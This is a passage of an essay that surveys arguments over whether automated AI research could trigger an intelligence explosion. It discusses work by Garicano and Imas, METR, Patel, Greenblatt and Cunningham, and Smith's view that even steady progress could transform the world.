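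According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each further unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

Garicano and Imas therefore agree with METR that progress sped up but disagree about what to expect next. Their finding matches what Bloom and colleagues found for human research, and it would be surprising if AI were an exception. But an explosion is still possible, because research effort may grow faster than the difficulty. The price of progress over the past few years also reflects the cost of human researchers. If AI can one day do the same work much more cheaply, the old relationship between spending and progress may not hold.

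METR looked for anything in algorithms, data, or computing for training and experiments that might stop progress within the next 12 months, and found no significant obstacles. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* had argued in July that training data might become such an obstacle, and Chan and colleagues later shared that concern. Outside fields such as mathematics and programming, AI cannot easily produce and check its own practice problems, and it still needs far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

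### The analogy with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research belongs with mathematics and programming. In passages that Smith quotes, Patel notes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by autumn 2026 one had solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI does best where someone can check the answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, and that AI research meets both conditions. He thinks much of the research consists of easy gains that anyone could find with enough persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields.

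Patel then estimates that one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work as a person. Today's AI works at about 10 times human speed and could run for all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. Together, these differences give a figure of roughly 42.

In Greenblatt's formula, fifty times as much work makes progress only about 8.6 times as fast if the computing for research stays the same, because experiments remain scarce. That would be a huge acceleration, but the speedup could be far smaller if work can replace computing less easily than his formula assumes.

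The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking results. A computer can confirm a proof with little computation, but the only sure way to find out whether a new training method works on the largest models may be to train one. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) divides AI research by how easily ideas can be tested. Changes to a model's instructions or the software around it can be tested quickly and cheaply, so agents can try many variations. The main training of a model takes so long and costs so much that people may need to think deeply about what to try. On this account, Patel's claim holds for some AI research but not for the main training, where feedback is slowest.

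Cunningham also says that for the process to sustain itself, each generation of agents would have to improve the next by more than the previous generation had improved it, without human input. A single doubling of speed with people still in charge cannot show this. A company could test for it by letting successive models work on the same research problem, with the same computing power and no human help, and comparing how much each one achieved. If the gains grew from one model to the next, Patel's view would look much stronger.

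### Whether an explosion would make much difference

Smith is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and doubts that this is the right question to argue about. One reason is that if some level of ability sets off an explosion, slower progress only delays it. Halving the rate of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks that if people were frightened enough, governments could agree to slow AI down but not to stop it. He also expects AI safety research to fall behind as soon as an explosion starts.

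Smith's arithmetic is sound, but the value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Two years would be long enough to improve computer security, write laws or collect the measurements that Cunningham and colleagues asked for. Smith assumes that none of this would affect how an explosion turned out. That may be true of an explosion that takes days, but it is much less obvious for one that takes a year or two and begins while people are still running the laboratories.

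His second reason is that ordinary progress is already fast enough to transform the world. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems no mathematician had solved, and most people did not call that an explosion. If progress continues at its present steady rate, he expects machines to surpass people at most things within a fairly small number of years, even if they never improve themselves without human help.

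This is a good reminder that AI progress could matter without an explosion. If he is right, Naam and METR mostly disagree about timing, which still matters to anyone who has to prepare. At a steady pace, each new model is a fair guide to how capable the next one will be, and Anthropic's delay in disclosing its unreleased models hides a few months of progress. If the pace doubled every year, the same delay would hide twice as much progress as the year before, and the public would be planning around models that the companies had long since surpassed.
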